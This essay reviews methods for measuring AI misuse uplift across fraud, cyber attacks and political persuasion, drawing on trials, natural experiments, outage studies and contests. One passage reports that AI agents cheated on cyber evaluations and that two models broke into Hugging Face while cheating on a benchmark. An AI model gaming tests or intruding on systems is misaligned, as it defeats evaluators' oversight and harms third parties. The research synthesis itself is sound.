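A shoe ad works on the person who sees it, but a fraudster in one region can defraud someone in another. Suppose half the regions get a filter that cuts fraud committed from those regions by 20%. Suppose also that a tenth of frauds target someone in the fraudster's own region, and the rest are spread evenly across the country. Fraud against people in treated regions would fall by 11%, and fraud against people in the other regions by 9%. The trial would show a difference of about 2 points, even though the filter cut fraud from the treated regions by 20%. Researchers call this leakage between groups a *spillover*. Counting frauds by where the fraudster lives would avoid it, but police often don't know where that is.

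People can also evade a regional restriction. In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for four weeks over privacy concerns. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Italy with the rest of the EU and found a rise in the use of tools for getting round internet blocks, such as virtual private networks.

Others may not need to evade a regional restriction, because they can use open-weight models, which no one can withdraw from a region once people have downloaded them. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, count over 1.7 million customised models on one hosting site. Restricting one company's model in a region therefore shows only what that model adds to the alternatives.

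The last difficulty is counting the harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found no comprehensive and reliable statistics on harm from AI-made fakes, partly because institutions hesitate to disclose fraud. Researchers can compare percentage changes to allow for constant differences in reporting, such as one region always reporting half of its frauds and another a quarter. But this doesn't work if reporting changes with the treatment, for instance because publicity about a new filter leads more victims to come forward.

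These problems rule out a regional experiment on biological attacks. Such attacks are so rare that every region would almost certainly record none, whether or not AI made them more likely.

Intrusions into computer systems are common enough for such an experiment, but the attackers may be anywhere in the world. Researchers could instead randomise potential victims, for example by choosing at random which organisations first receive an AI tool for finding flaws in their own systems. The tool might also detect intrusions that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, so researchers would need a way of counting intrusions that doesn't depend on it. Even then, the experiment would measure how well the tool protects organisations, not how much AI helps attackers.

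Fraud is more promising, because it has many victims and their losses can be measured in money. A bank could introduce a new scam warning in randomly chosen regions. But the warning might drive scammers to the other regions. If fraud fell by 10% where the warning was introduced and rose by 10% elsewhere, the trial would show a gap of 20 percentage points even though total fraud hadn't changed. The trial also wouldn't show how much of the fraud depended on AI. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, 2026) reports that systematic evidence is lacking even on how AI might help with such crimes.

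Persuasion fits the method best. As with an ad, the person who talks to the chatbot is the person it may influence, so a company could usually randomise individuals. Randomising regions would be useful mainly where people pass on what they have heard, or where the outcome is the vote count in each district. The ethical limit still applies, so a company could test a safeguard against manipulation but couldn't make its chatbot more manipulative in half the country.

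### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

People sometimes lose access to AI for reasons unrelated to research, and economists can treat this as a *natural experiment*. No published study appears to have used one to compare misuse by people who lost access with misuse by similar people who kept it. Existing studies mostly measure ordinary work, but they show how well the method works for studying AI.

Italy's ban is the best-known case. Kreitmeir and Raschky first studied its effect on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Their later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more programmers and used different measures of output. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed programmers for four months. All three analyses used difference-in-differences.

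| | Programmers | Compared with | Period during the ban | Effect of losing ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | over 8,000 | Austria, France | First two working days | About 50% fewer software releases, among those who listed an employer or other organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | First four working days | Higher output among less experienced programmers, slightly less routine work by experienced ones |
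| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | All four weeks | 6.4% lower productivity |

The results differ even in direction. Kreitmeir and Raschky's later version implies that ChatGPT held back less experienced programmers, while Bonabi and colleagues found that their productivity rose the most. The 50% fall in releases was also the only significant result among eight estimates for those two days. Bonabi and colleagues reasonably argue that a few days are too short to judge software projects, but a longer period leaves more time for something else to change in Italy but not in France.

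Only one country lost ChatGPT, so anything else that affected Italian programmers that month becomes part of the estimate, no matter how many programmers these studies include. The ban was also partial, since GitHub's AI coding tool, Copilot, still worked. *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023) describes a study that looked instead at the stock market value of Italian firms, which is even further from misuse.

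### What happens when AI services fail

Outages are shorter than a ban, but there are many of them. Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* compares each of 21 full ChatGPT outages during US trading hours with the same times of day on the previous five trading days. With a similar method, researchers at Singapore Management University found that share trading fell by roughly 10% while ChatGPT was down.

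In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) built a register of 5,868 AI outages and compared it with trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Of the outage studies, this is the closest to misuse. Some automated traders on Ethereum carry out "sandwich attacks". Their software detects that someone is about to buy, buys first to push up the price, and sells immediately after that person's purchase, at their expense. Other bots profit from price differences between markets without targeting a particular victim. The blockchain records the trades and the release of new trading programs.

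On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of traders releasing a new program fell to 0.67 of its usual level (95% interval 0.49 to 0.92). Releases of other kinds of program barely changed, which suggests that the outage caused the drop. Sandwich attacks by existing bots continued as usual. So a short outage can delay new tools without reducing attacks, and researchers who withheld AI for a few days and counted only attacks could wrongly conclude that AI made no difference.

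Even the fall in new programs is weak evidence about attackers. Wu doesn't report the fall separately for sandwich attacks, and most of the traders in the data did something other than sandwich attacks. Some of the lost work was only postponed, as releases seem to have rebounded on the third day. The total over four days was down by 15%, with an interval from a 31% fall to almost no change.

Outage studies rely on outages happening at times unrelated to what people are doing, which isn't always true. Among the outages in Wu's register with a known cause, 19% came from too much demand, which is most likely when people are busiest. Another 27% began with a cloud provider, whose failure could disrupt other tools too, although accounting for cloud failures didn't change Wu's result.

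An outage also differs from never having had AI. Someone who relies on a chatbot may be helpless when it suddenly stops, even though they would have managed if they had learned to work without it. But Wu cites a study in which customer support workers who had used an AI assistant for months kept their faster pace when it went down, presumably because they had learned from it.

### Releases, laws and the restrictions on Grok

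Luu and Samuel did measure misuse. They counted weekly reports of malicious internet addresses before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and estimated an immediate increase of 1.12 million reports a week, or about 24%. Reports of cryptocurrency scams also jumped, by 722 a week.

But Luu and Samuel had no control group, and other events could explain the increases, such as the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX that same month. They acknowledge that adding a control series would strengthen the method. Reports of malicious addresses also jumped at once and then levelled off, whereas malicious activity caused by ChatGPT should have grown as more criminals learned to use it. A change in who was reporting, or how, would fit that pattern better.

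*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) tracks how discussion of AI on cybercrime forums changed as companies released new models. The releases of Claude 4 and GPT-5 coincided with a sharp rise in threads about AI's effect on jobs. This is useful evidence of what people on these forums care about, but it doesn't measure attacks.

Another study measured misuse and had a comparison, but it examined the effect of a law rather than a loss of access. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) looks at a section of the forum 4chan where most posts request sexual deepfakes of real people. It compares the section with a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of other series chosen to match the section's path before the law. After the US passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act against such images, the section had on average about 3,300 more posts than the synthetic control.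 The two had not matched closely before the law, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The result still suggests that a restriction can move misuse from one place to another, which a study of a single website would miss.

The restrictions on Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, may offer a better natural experiment. In January 2026, after users had made large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children, Grok's developer limited image generation to paying users (Nolan, 2026). Days later X said it would block edits that undress people, but only in places where they are illegal (Channels TV, 2026). Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, followed by the Philippines (SpaceDaily, *Fury over Grok sexualized images despite new restrictions*, 2026). Access therefore changed at different times in different countries, and the images themselves were the harm, so researchers wouldn't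 have to trace them to a later crime.

Even here the comparison would be difficult, because the bans followed a global outcry and the number of images might have fallen anyway once attention moved on. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Grok Still Allows Undressing of Women, Despite New Geo-based Restrictions* reports that the regional block didn't fully work. It also cites an estimate of about one non-consensual sexual image a minute, whereas Nolan reported thousands an hour, at least 30 times as many. X has the records to resolve this discrepancy. The next time it adds a safeguard that it can't introduce everywhere at once, it could randomise the order of countries and publish the number of such images made in each.

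## Cyber attacks: help per person, number of attempts and AI acting alone

Unlike a biological attack, a cyber attack can be carried out by volunteers from start to finish without hurting anyone. They try to break into a practice system with deliberate flaws, and prove they have succeeded by finding a hidden piece of text, an exercise known as *capture the flag*. The outcome is an actual break-in rather than a written plan, although usually nobody is defending the system.

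### Two trials with people

In 2024 Meta tested its Llama 3 405B model on 62 employees (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, 2024). Half were experts at attacking computer systems, and half had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Everyone spent an hour on one challenge without a language model, then an hour on another of similar difficulty with Llama's help. With Llama, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and experts completed 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant.

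Everyone worked without Llama first, so the 22% includes whatever novices learned in their first hour. Other problems could have hidden a benefit from Llama. Some second sessions overlapped with volunteers' meetings, and some volunteers waited for long answers to finish because they thought the observers wanted the complete output. Starting half the volunteers with Llama would have balanced these effects between the two conditions. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the study could detect only large effects. The model is also now more than two years old.

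RAND ran a randomised trial for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) between September 2025 and January 2026 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). The 157 participants attempted three chains of tasks, each amounting to a complete attack, and half could use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was higher with AI by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. The estimates were generally not statistically significant.

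An 18-point gain is large, but the trial was too small to confirm it. If 20% of novices succeeded without AI, detecting a rise to 38% would take about 96 novices per group, and the trial had about 78 people of all skill levels per group. Showing that novices gain more than technical people would take a larger trial. If AI raised the technical people's success rate from 40% to 45%, detecting the 13-point difference between the two gains would take about 410 people in each of four groups.

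AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it gave novices some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical people. But these figures leave out everyone who failed, and AI may have changed who finished. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. The trial therefore measured models with their safeguards on, and an attacker who had removed the safeguards might gain more.

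### Competitions and a single learner

Competitions attract far more people than trials do, but the teams choose whether to use AI. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams in a November 2025 contest. On average, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams. Teams able to set up an agent may also be more skilled or more committed, so some of that gap is probably selection bias.

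The 3.2 also depends on how Hack The Box calculated it, which was to divide the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' for each of the 36 challenges and average the ratios. Suppose half of each side solves an easy challenge, while 5% of AI teams and 1% of human teams solve a hard one. The ratios are 1 and 5, which average 3, even though the AI teams' combined solve rate is only 8% higher. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the actual solve rates were 27% for AI teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of 1.7. That comparison has its own selection problem, because it drops more than half of the human teams and only about a quarter of the AI teams.

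Comparing one year's contest with the next is no better. According to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, fifteen teams solved every challenge in Hack The Box's 2026 event, up from three in 2025, but the challenges, the entrants and their tools had all changed.

*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a university contest in which every team used language models and chose how much to let them work alone. Autonomous agents and mixed approaches completed more of the challenges that required repeated testing. However, the organisers offered bonus credit for autonomous approaches, which may have attracted the stronger teams. The contest can't measure uplift because no team worked without AI.

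*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one of its two authors, an undergraduate who had never tried hacking, for almost a year. It compared her results using an AI agent with those of 29 people who had attempted the same challenges, but used no significance tests because it followed only one person. Her notes on how the agent gave her an overview and a structure to work within could help in designing a trial. But she had about six years' experience of running computer systems, and nobody can tell how she would have done without the agent.

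### When AI does the whole task

In Meta's and RAND's trials, people carried out the attacks themselves, sometimes with a chatbot's help. If an AI agent can do the whole task, researchers need to compare three groups: people alone, people with AI, and AI alone. Zhang and colleagues did this in biology and found that AI alone often did better than novices using it.

RAND later tested AI acting alone, the group missing from its cyber trial. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running two models from 2026. It solved every challenge for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful cyber knowledge in their instructions and intervened only when a process got stuck.

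| RAND's challenges | Person alone | Person with 2025 AI | 2026 agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest chain | Some succeeded | 18 points higher for novices, 5 for technical people | Solved |
| Harder chains | Almost nobody succeeded | Almost nobody succeeded | Solved |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |

By the spring of 2026, a novice who could install Claude Code could have completed these attacks, though someone who saw only the first two columns of results could conclude that they were beyond novices.

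The table doesn't show how much of the change came from taking the person out, because the agent also used newer models. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes an AISI estimate that the length of cyber task a model can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. Over the eight months between the two sets of models, that implies tasks about three times as long. In at least one case, a model also built on progress a different model had already made on the target. A cleaner test would compare people using a model with an agent running on the same model during the same period.

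Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, came closer to this. They gave 41 people in a 24-hour university contest an AI assistant, and ran AI agents on the same 17 new challenges. The best agent cost $96 and scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place. Tang and colleagues attribute the people's lower scores largely to poor prompts and missing context. However, that agent was the best of 12 configurations, so its score overstates what someone would get by choosing one at random.

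AI agents can also compete with professionals. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked ten professionals to look for flaws in a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, outscored nine of the ten. But results for AI acting alone depend heavily on the software around the model. OpenAI's GPT-5 outscored half of the professionals when it ran inside ARTEMIS, but came last inside another agent.

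People who do worse with AI than AI does alone may not do so for long. They could match the agent by handing it the whole task and not intervening, and many people in Tang and colleagues' contest delegated more as the hours passed. A trial of people using a chatbot can therefore become out of date as soon as its participants learn to delegate. The score for AI acting alone is a better guide to what a novice could soon do.

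Agents have improved since these studies. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes AISI's finding that a version of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed one simulated network attack in six of ten attempts and a harder one in three of ten. If attempts at the harder attack were independent and succeeded 30% of the time, ten more would have a 97% chance of producing at least one success. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. It could be as low as 7%, but even then the chance of at least one success in ten more attempts would be about 50%. On a defended network, each failure might also alert someone.

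Test scores for agents need checking too, because AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cyber benchmark. They used at least three previously unknown flaws. No person had decided to attack Hugging Face, so comparing people with and without AI would miss this kind of harm.

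### From success per attempt to expected harm

A trial measures how likely people are to succeed at a task that researchers assign to them. The harm also depends on how often people try and how much damage they do when they succeed:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to nine kinds of attack and splits attempts into the number of attackers and how often each one tries. It calls a rise in the chance of success "efficacy uplift" and a rise in total attempts "volume uplift". A third category, "target uplift", covers attackers who move on to larger or better-defended victims.

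In the invented example below, AI makes attacks quicker to launch but no more likely to work.

| Invented example | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 2% |
| Successes | 20 | 200 |
| Harm per success | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected harm | $1 million | $10 million |

If AI let attackers try ten times as many targets with the same 2% success rate, harm would rise tenfold. A trial that gave each volunteer one target would show no uplift, because the success rate would be 2% in both groups. A shop would make the same mistake if it judged an ad only by the share of visitors who bought something, when the ad had brought in ten times as many visitors.

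Attempts could rise simply because they become cheaper. Lin and colleagues put the cost of some versions of ARTEMIS at $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. Suppose an attempt takes an hour and has a 2% chance of earning a criminal $1,000. It earns $20 on average, so the criminal loses $40 by hiring a professional but makes $2 by using ARTEMIS. Anthropic says that adding more agents is arguably easier than finding more human experts.

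Early users of the cyber models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in spring 2026 told Axios that the main advance was in speed, scale and turning more flaws into working attacks, rather than in new kinds of hacking (*New AI tools speed up known hacking tactics, early testers say*, 2026).

Researchers could measure part of this by giving volunteers a week and many targets, then counting total successes. They still couldn't tell whether AI leads more people to become attackers, because they recruit the volunteers and ask them to attack. RAND's finding that AI helped novices get started suggests that AI might have this effect.

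Ten times as many attempts may cause less than ten times the harm, because new attackers may be less skilled and may go after the same victims. If the chance of success in the example fell to 1% and the harm per success to $25,000, the total harm would be $2.5 million, or 2.5 times the original. In Murray and colleagues' models, the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest source of change. Their estimators gave the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure as reasons.

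That is weak evidence, because for eight of the nine kinds of attack the estimators were copies of Claude instructed to answer as cybersecurity experts. Nine human experts estimated figures for the remaining kind, ransomware attacks on smaller firms, and Claude's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than theirs. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

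### Novices, criminals and state teams

An average over all attackers can hide a large effect on one group. An average hid such an effect at eBay, where search ads influenced new and occasional buyers but not frequent ones. The group with the largest uplift also does not necessarily cause the most additional harm.

| Invented example | What AI changes | Harm without AI | Harm with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
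| Novices: 10,000 attempts, $10,000 per success | Success rises from 0.1% to 1% | $0.1 million | $1 million |
| Skilled criminals: 10% succeed, $200,000 per success | Attempts rise from 1,000 to 3,000 | $20 million | $60 million |
| State teams: 10 attempts, $20 million per success | Success rises from 50% to 60% | $100 million | $120 million |

A trial with novices would show a risk ratio of 10, yet novices add only $0.9 million of harm. Skilled criminals add $40 million, the most of any group, even though a trial with them would show no uplift.

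Both Meta's trial and RAND's suggest that AI increases novices' success more than skilled people's, but neither could establish this. The Hack The Box contest shows a similar pattern. The AI teams' advantage in solving challenges was 3.2 times across all teams but 1.69 times among the top 5%, while their advantage in speed was 1.4 times across all teams and about 4 times among the top 5%. If that reflects the effect of AI, skilled attackers would gain mainly by making more attempts, which a trial of success rates would not detect. But the top 5% of 120 AI teams is only six teams, and in RAND's trial novices' speed seemed to improve most.

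Skill still matters outside contests. People testing the newest cyber models told Axios that the models may need considerable human expertise to work well (*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026). RAND's agent needed almost none, probably because a capture-the-flag challenge supplies a target that is certain to have a flaw. Experienced criminals may still have an advantage in finding a worthwhile target and using the access afterwards.

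State teams already have experts, but not enough of them. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that AI will help states mainly by easing this shortage, letting them run sophisticated operations on a larger scale. No trial can recruit such teams. The professionals in the university network study can reasonably stand in for state teams on some skills, but Lin and colleagues didn't test professionals working with ARTEMIS.

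Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether AI helped low-skilled or high-skilled attackers more. In their model, AI even reduced the risk of espionage by the most capable states. This was partly an artefact, because Claude gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and so left out some of the worst outcomes.

Companies can limit their strongest models to vetted users. But AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, so these limits may delay novices and criminals by only about half a year.

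### When defenders use AI too

The same models can help defenders find and fix flaws, and a trial of attackers alone does not measure that help. In the next invented example, researchers randomly assign AI to attackers and defenders and record the share of attacks that succeed.

| Invented example | Defenders without AI | Defenders with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers without AI | 10% | 4% |
| Attackers with AI | 30% | 12% |

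A trial of attackers alone would show an uplift of 20 percentage points. If both sides adopt AI, the attackers' success rate rises by only 2 points, from 10% to 12%. Sperisen and colleagues therefore call for tests with active defenders, but warn that these are expensive and that the results depend on how good the defenders are.

There is less evidence on defenders than on attackers. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) reports that people got significantly better at detecting intrusions while working with a language model. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial in which 60 software developers will repair flawed programs both with and without AI. Hidden security tests will catch repairs that pass the visible checks but leave the flaw in place. In a pilot with eight doctoral students, 8 of 16 repairs with AI were secure, compared with 7 of 16 without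 it, so the pilot provides almost no evidence about AI's effect.

Defenders may also adopt AI unevenly. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that protecting every part of a network with the best AI may become too expensive, while an attacker can still afford to target one part. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* says attackers may have the advantage until defences are widely used, and that hospitals and schools may struggle to keep up.

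Suppose that half of the 10,000 attempts in the earlier example are against organisations whose AI cuts the chance of success from 2% to 0.2%. Successes would fall from 200 to 110, still more than five times the original 20. If attackers then moved all their attempts to organisations without such protection, successes would rise back to 200.

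## Persuasion: from paid participants to people who can look away

Persuasion is the kind of AI misuse closest to advertising. The people a chatbot tries to influence are ordinary voters or shoppers, so researchers can recruit thousands of them instead of having to find stand-ins for criminals. Small effects also matter, because half a percentage point can decide a close election. The largest persuasion study so far had about 500 times as many participants as the laboratory trial of novices. But nearly all of these experiments pay people to read a chatbot's messages, whereas a voter can delete a campaign's text message without reading it.

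### What happens when people are paid to listen

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 UK adults. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted ratings by 11.8 points and xAI's Grok 3 by 9.1. Models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence, while tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than a point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

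It is harder to change people's minds about candidates than about policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk to a model that favoured one of the leading candidates in a US, Canadian or Polish election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). This shift is about four times the effect of a typical campaign ad, though it doesn't mean that 3.9% of these voters switched sides. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so a real campaign might have a different effect.

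Two other studies compared AI with human persuaders. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot against videos, including real campaign ads. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against debating champions and professional canvassers. The table shows AI's effect in each study compared with no persuasion.

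| Study | People | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | 9 to 12 points for leading models | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect left after a month |
| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | 5,198 | About 13 points | About 5 points after five weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 6,923 | About 13 points | 1.9 points after five to ten months |

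The points aren't quite comparable, because Chen and colleagues counted the share of people who supported a policy and the other two measured average agreement. Still, most of the effect disappeared within months. The 1.9-point estimate has a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.3, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. A campaign would therefore want to hold its conversations shortly before the vote.

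### Changing minds and getting signatures

A change of opinion is a proxy for the action a campaign wants. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

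Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, changes in opinion were almost uncorrelated with gains in signatures (r = 0.05), but with so few combinations, a true correlation of about 0.5 would also fit the data. The second experiment gives a clearer reason to doubt that changes in opinion predict signatures. Of eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for gaining signatures, at 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for the best. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A study that measured only opinions would miss most of the effect on signatures, just as counting clicks misses people who see an ad and buy in a shop.

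AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. In the contest with human experts, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers increased it by 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

### How many people would listen by choice?

Three quantities determine what a persuasion campaign achieves: the effect on someone who pays attention, the share of people who would pay attention by choice, and the cost of reaching them. They combine as follows:

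effect across everyone contacted = share who attend × effect on those who attend

cost per person persuaded = (cost per contact ÷ share who attend + cost per chat) ÷ effect on those who attend.

Suppose a campaign texts a million people at 3 cents each, and each chat with its AI costs another 5 cents.

| Invented example | Share who chat | Effect on them | Effect across everyone texted | Cost per person persuaded |
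|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chats, as in a paid survey | 100% | 5 points | 5 points | $1.60 |
| People choose whether to chat | 2% | 5 points | 0.1 points | $31 |
| Those who choose to chat are harder to persuade | 2% | 2 points | 0.04 points | $78 |

In the second row, 20,000 people chat and 1,000 of them change their minds. The 0.1 points is an intention-to-treat effect. Nearly all the money goes on unanswered texts, so a chatbot that cost nothing to run would save only a dollar per person persuaded.

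Response rates in real campaigns have been even lower than 2%. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million undecided voters in support of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting, reported 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, or about one per 100, according to Javaid's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026).

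Taylor won easily, but crediting the chatbot with the win would be attribution, which doesn't show that the chatbot caused it. If the chatbot had persuaded 5% of the people who replied, it would have gained Taylor about 500 votes. Even that estimate may be too high, because people who answer a text about a candidate may already support that candidate.

Field experiments on ordinary campaigning find effects closer to the invented 0.1 points than to the survey results. Kalla and Broockman's review of 49 such experiments, cited by Chen and colleagues, found that campaign contact in general elections had minimal effects on people's choice of candidate. Another field experiment, *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), estimated the effect of text or email messages on intentions to vote Democrat for president at 0.3 to 0.5 points, which was not significant. Turnout is somewhat easier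 to change. Text messages raised it by 0.25 points in the 2018 US midterms, according to *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds* (Northeastern Global News).

No published field experiment appears to have randomly assigned voters to an AI conversation and measured how they voted. A campaign could run one by texting everyone and randomising only the people who reply, giving half of them a persuasive chatbot and half a neutral one. Like ghost ads, this confines the comparison to people the treatment can reach. Detecting a 5-point effect would take about 1,600 people per group, and the Wisconsin campaign got over 10,000 replies. If the campaign instead randomised who gets the first text, it would need about 3.9 million people per group to detect a change of 0.1 points in an evenly split electorate. The neutral chatbot can serve as a placebo here, unlike in a trial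 of attack planning, because these people didn't come to it for help with a task. Researchers would have to survey people about their votes, since ballots are secret, and would miss any effect of the first text on those who ignored it.

### Cost per persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues estimated these costs by recruiting people to talk to a chatbot. About $200 of Facebook and Instagram ads led to 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. Assuming that 5% of those people stayed persuaded, the share still persuaded after five weeks in their survey, each persuaded voter would cost $74. Paying people $1 to chat lowered this to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a site for paid survey participants, lowered it to $48.

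For comparison, Chen and colleagues estimated that YouTube ads which viewers can't skip cost $100 per persuaded voter. This figure assumes 5 cents per view and a real-world effect 1% as large as in the survey. The 1% was the lowest guess among 12 experts, whose median guess was 14%. Chen and colleagues made no such reduction for the chatbot, which they acknowledge may favor the chatbot in the comparison. They also found signs in the transcripts that people recruited through the ads were less engaged or persuadable than Prolific's participants.

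| Real effect as a share of the survey effect | Cost per voter, video ad | Cost per voter, chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Ad 1%, chatbot 100% (Chen and colleagues) | $100 | $48–74 |
| Ad 14%, chatbot 100% | $7 | $48–74 |
| 14% for both | $7 | $340–530 |

The chatbot probably needs a smaller reduction than the ad, because the cost of each conversation already accounts for everyone who scrolled past. But with the median expert's figure for the ad, the chatbot is more expensive even with no reduction of its own. Nobody has measured either percentage for these messages, so the finding that AI is cheaper depends on a guess.

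Chatbots are also harder to use on a large scale. When Chen and colleagues offered payment, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the ad wrote at least two messages. At that rate, an ad that reached 130 million Americans would gain about 57,000 votes.

The chatbots in this study ran on Anthropic models that are now well out of date. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven newer models persuaded people more than standard campaign ads did. Doubling the effect of a conversation would halve the cost per voter, but reach can vary by far more than a factor of two. Tappin, in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while hardly any message is tens of times as persuasive as the average one.

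### What would have persuaded people instead?

AI's apparent effect also depends on what researchers compare it with.

| AI conversation compared with | AI's advantage | Study |
|---|---|---|
| A chat about something else | About 13 points | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 |
| Members of the public | 8.2 points | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 points | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 |
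| Champion debaters | 4.6 points | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 |
| A 200-word message written by AI | 2.9 to 3.6 points | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 |
| A campaign ad or a teacher's video | None | Chen and colleagues, 2025 |

A written message from AI had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation, so interaction adds less than the first row might suggest. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) reports on another study, in which interactive chats changed attitudes no more than a single generic message did. This may be because those chats relied on techniques such as motivational interviewing rather than on facts, the approach that worked best in the 2025 experiments.

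The debaters lost to AI mainly because it writes faster. It averaged 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while they averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had trained against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. Text campaigns also use short messages. Convos, the firm behind the Wisconsin assistant, recommends that its bots write one sentence and then ask a question. AI may therefore lose much of its advantage in these campaigns, although it could still talk to far more people than a team of canvassers.

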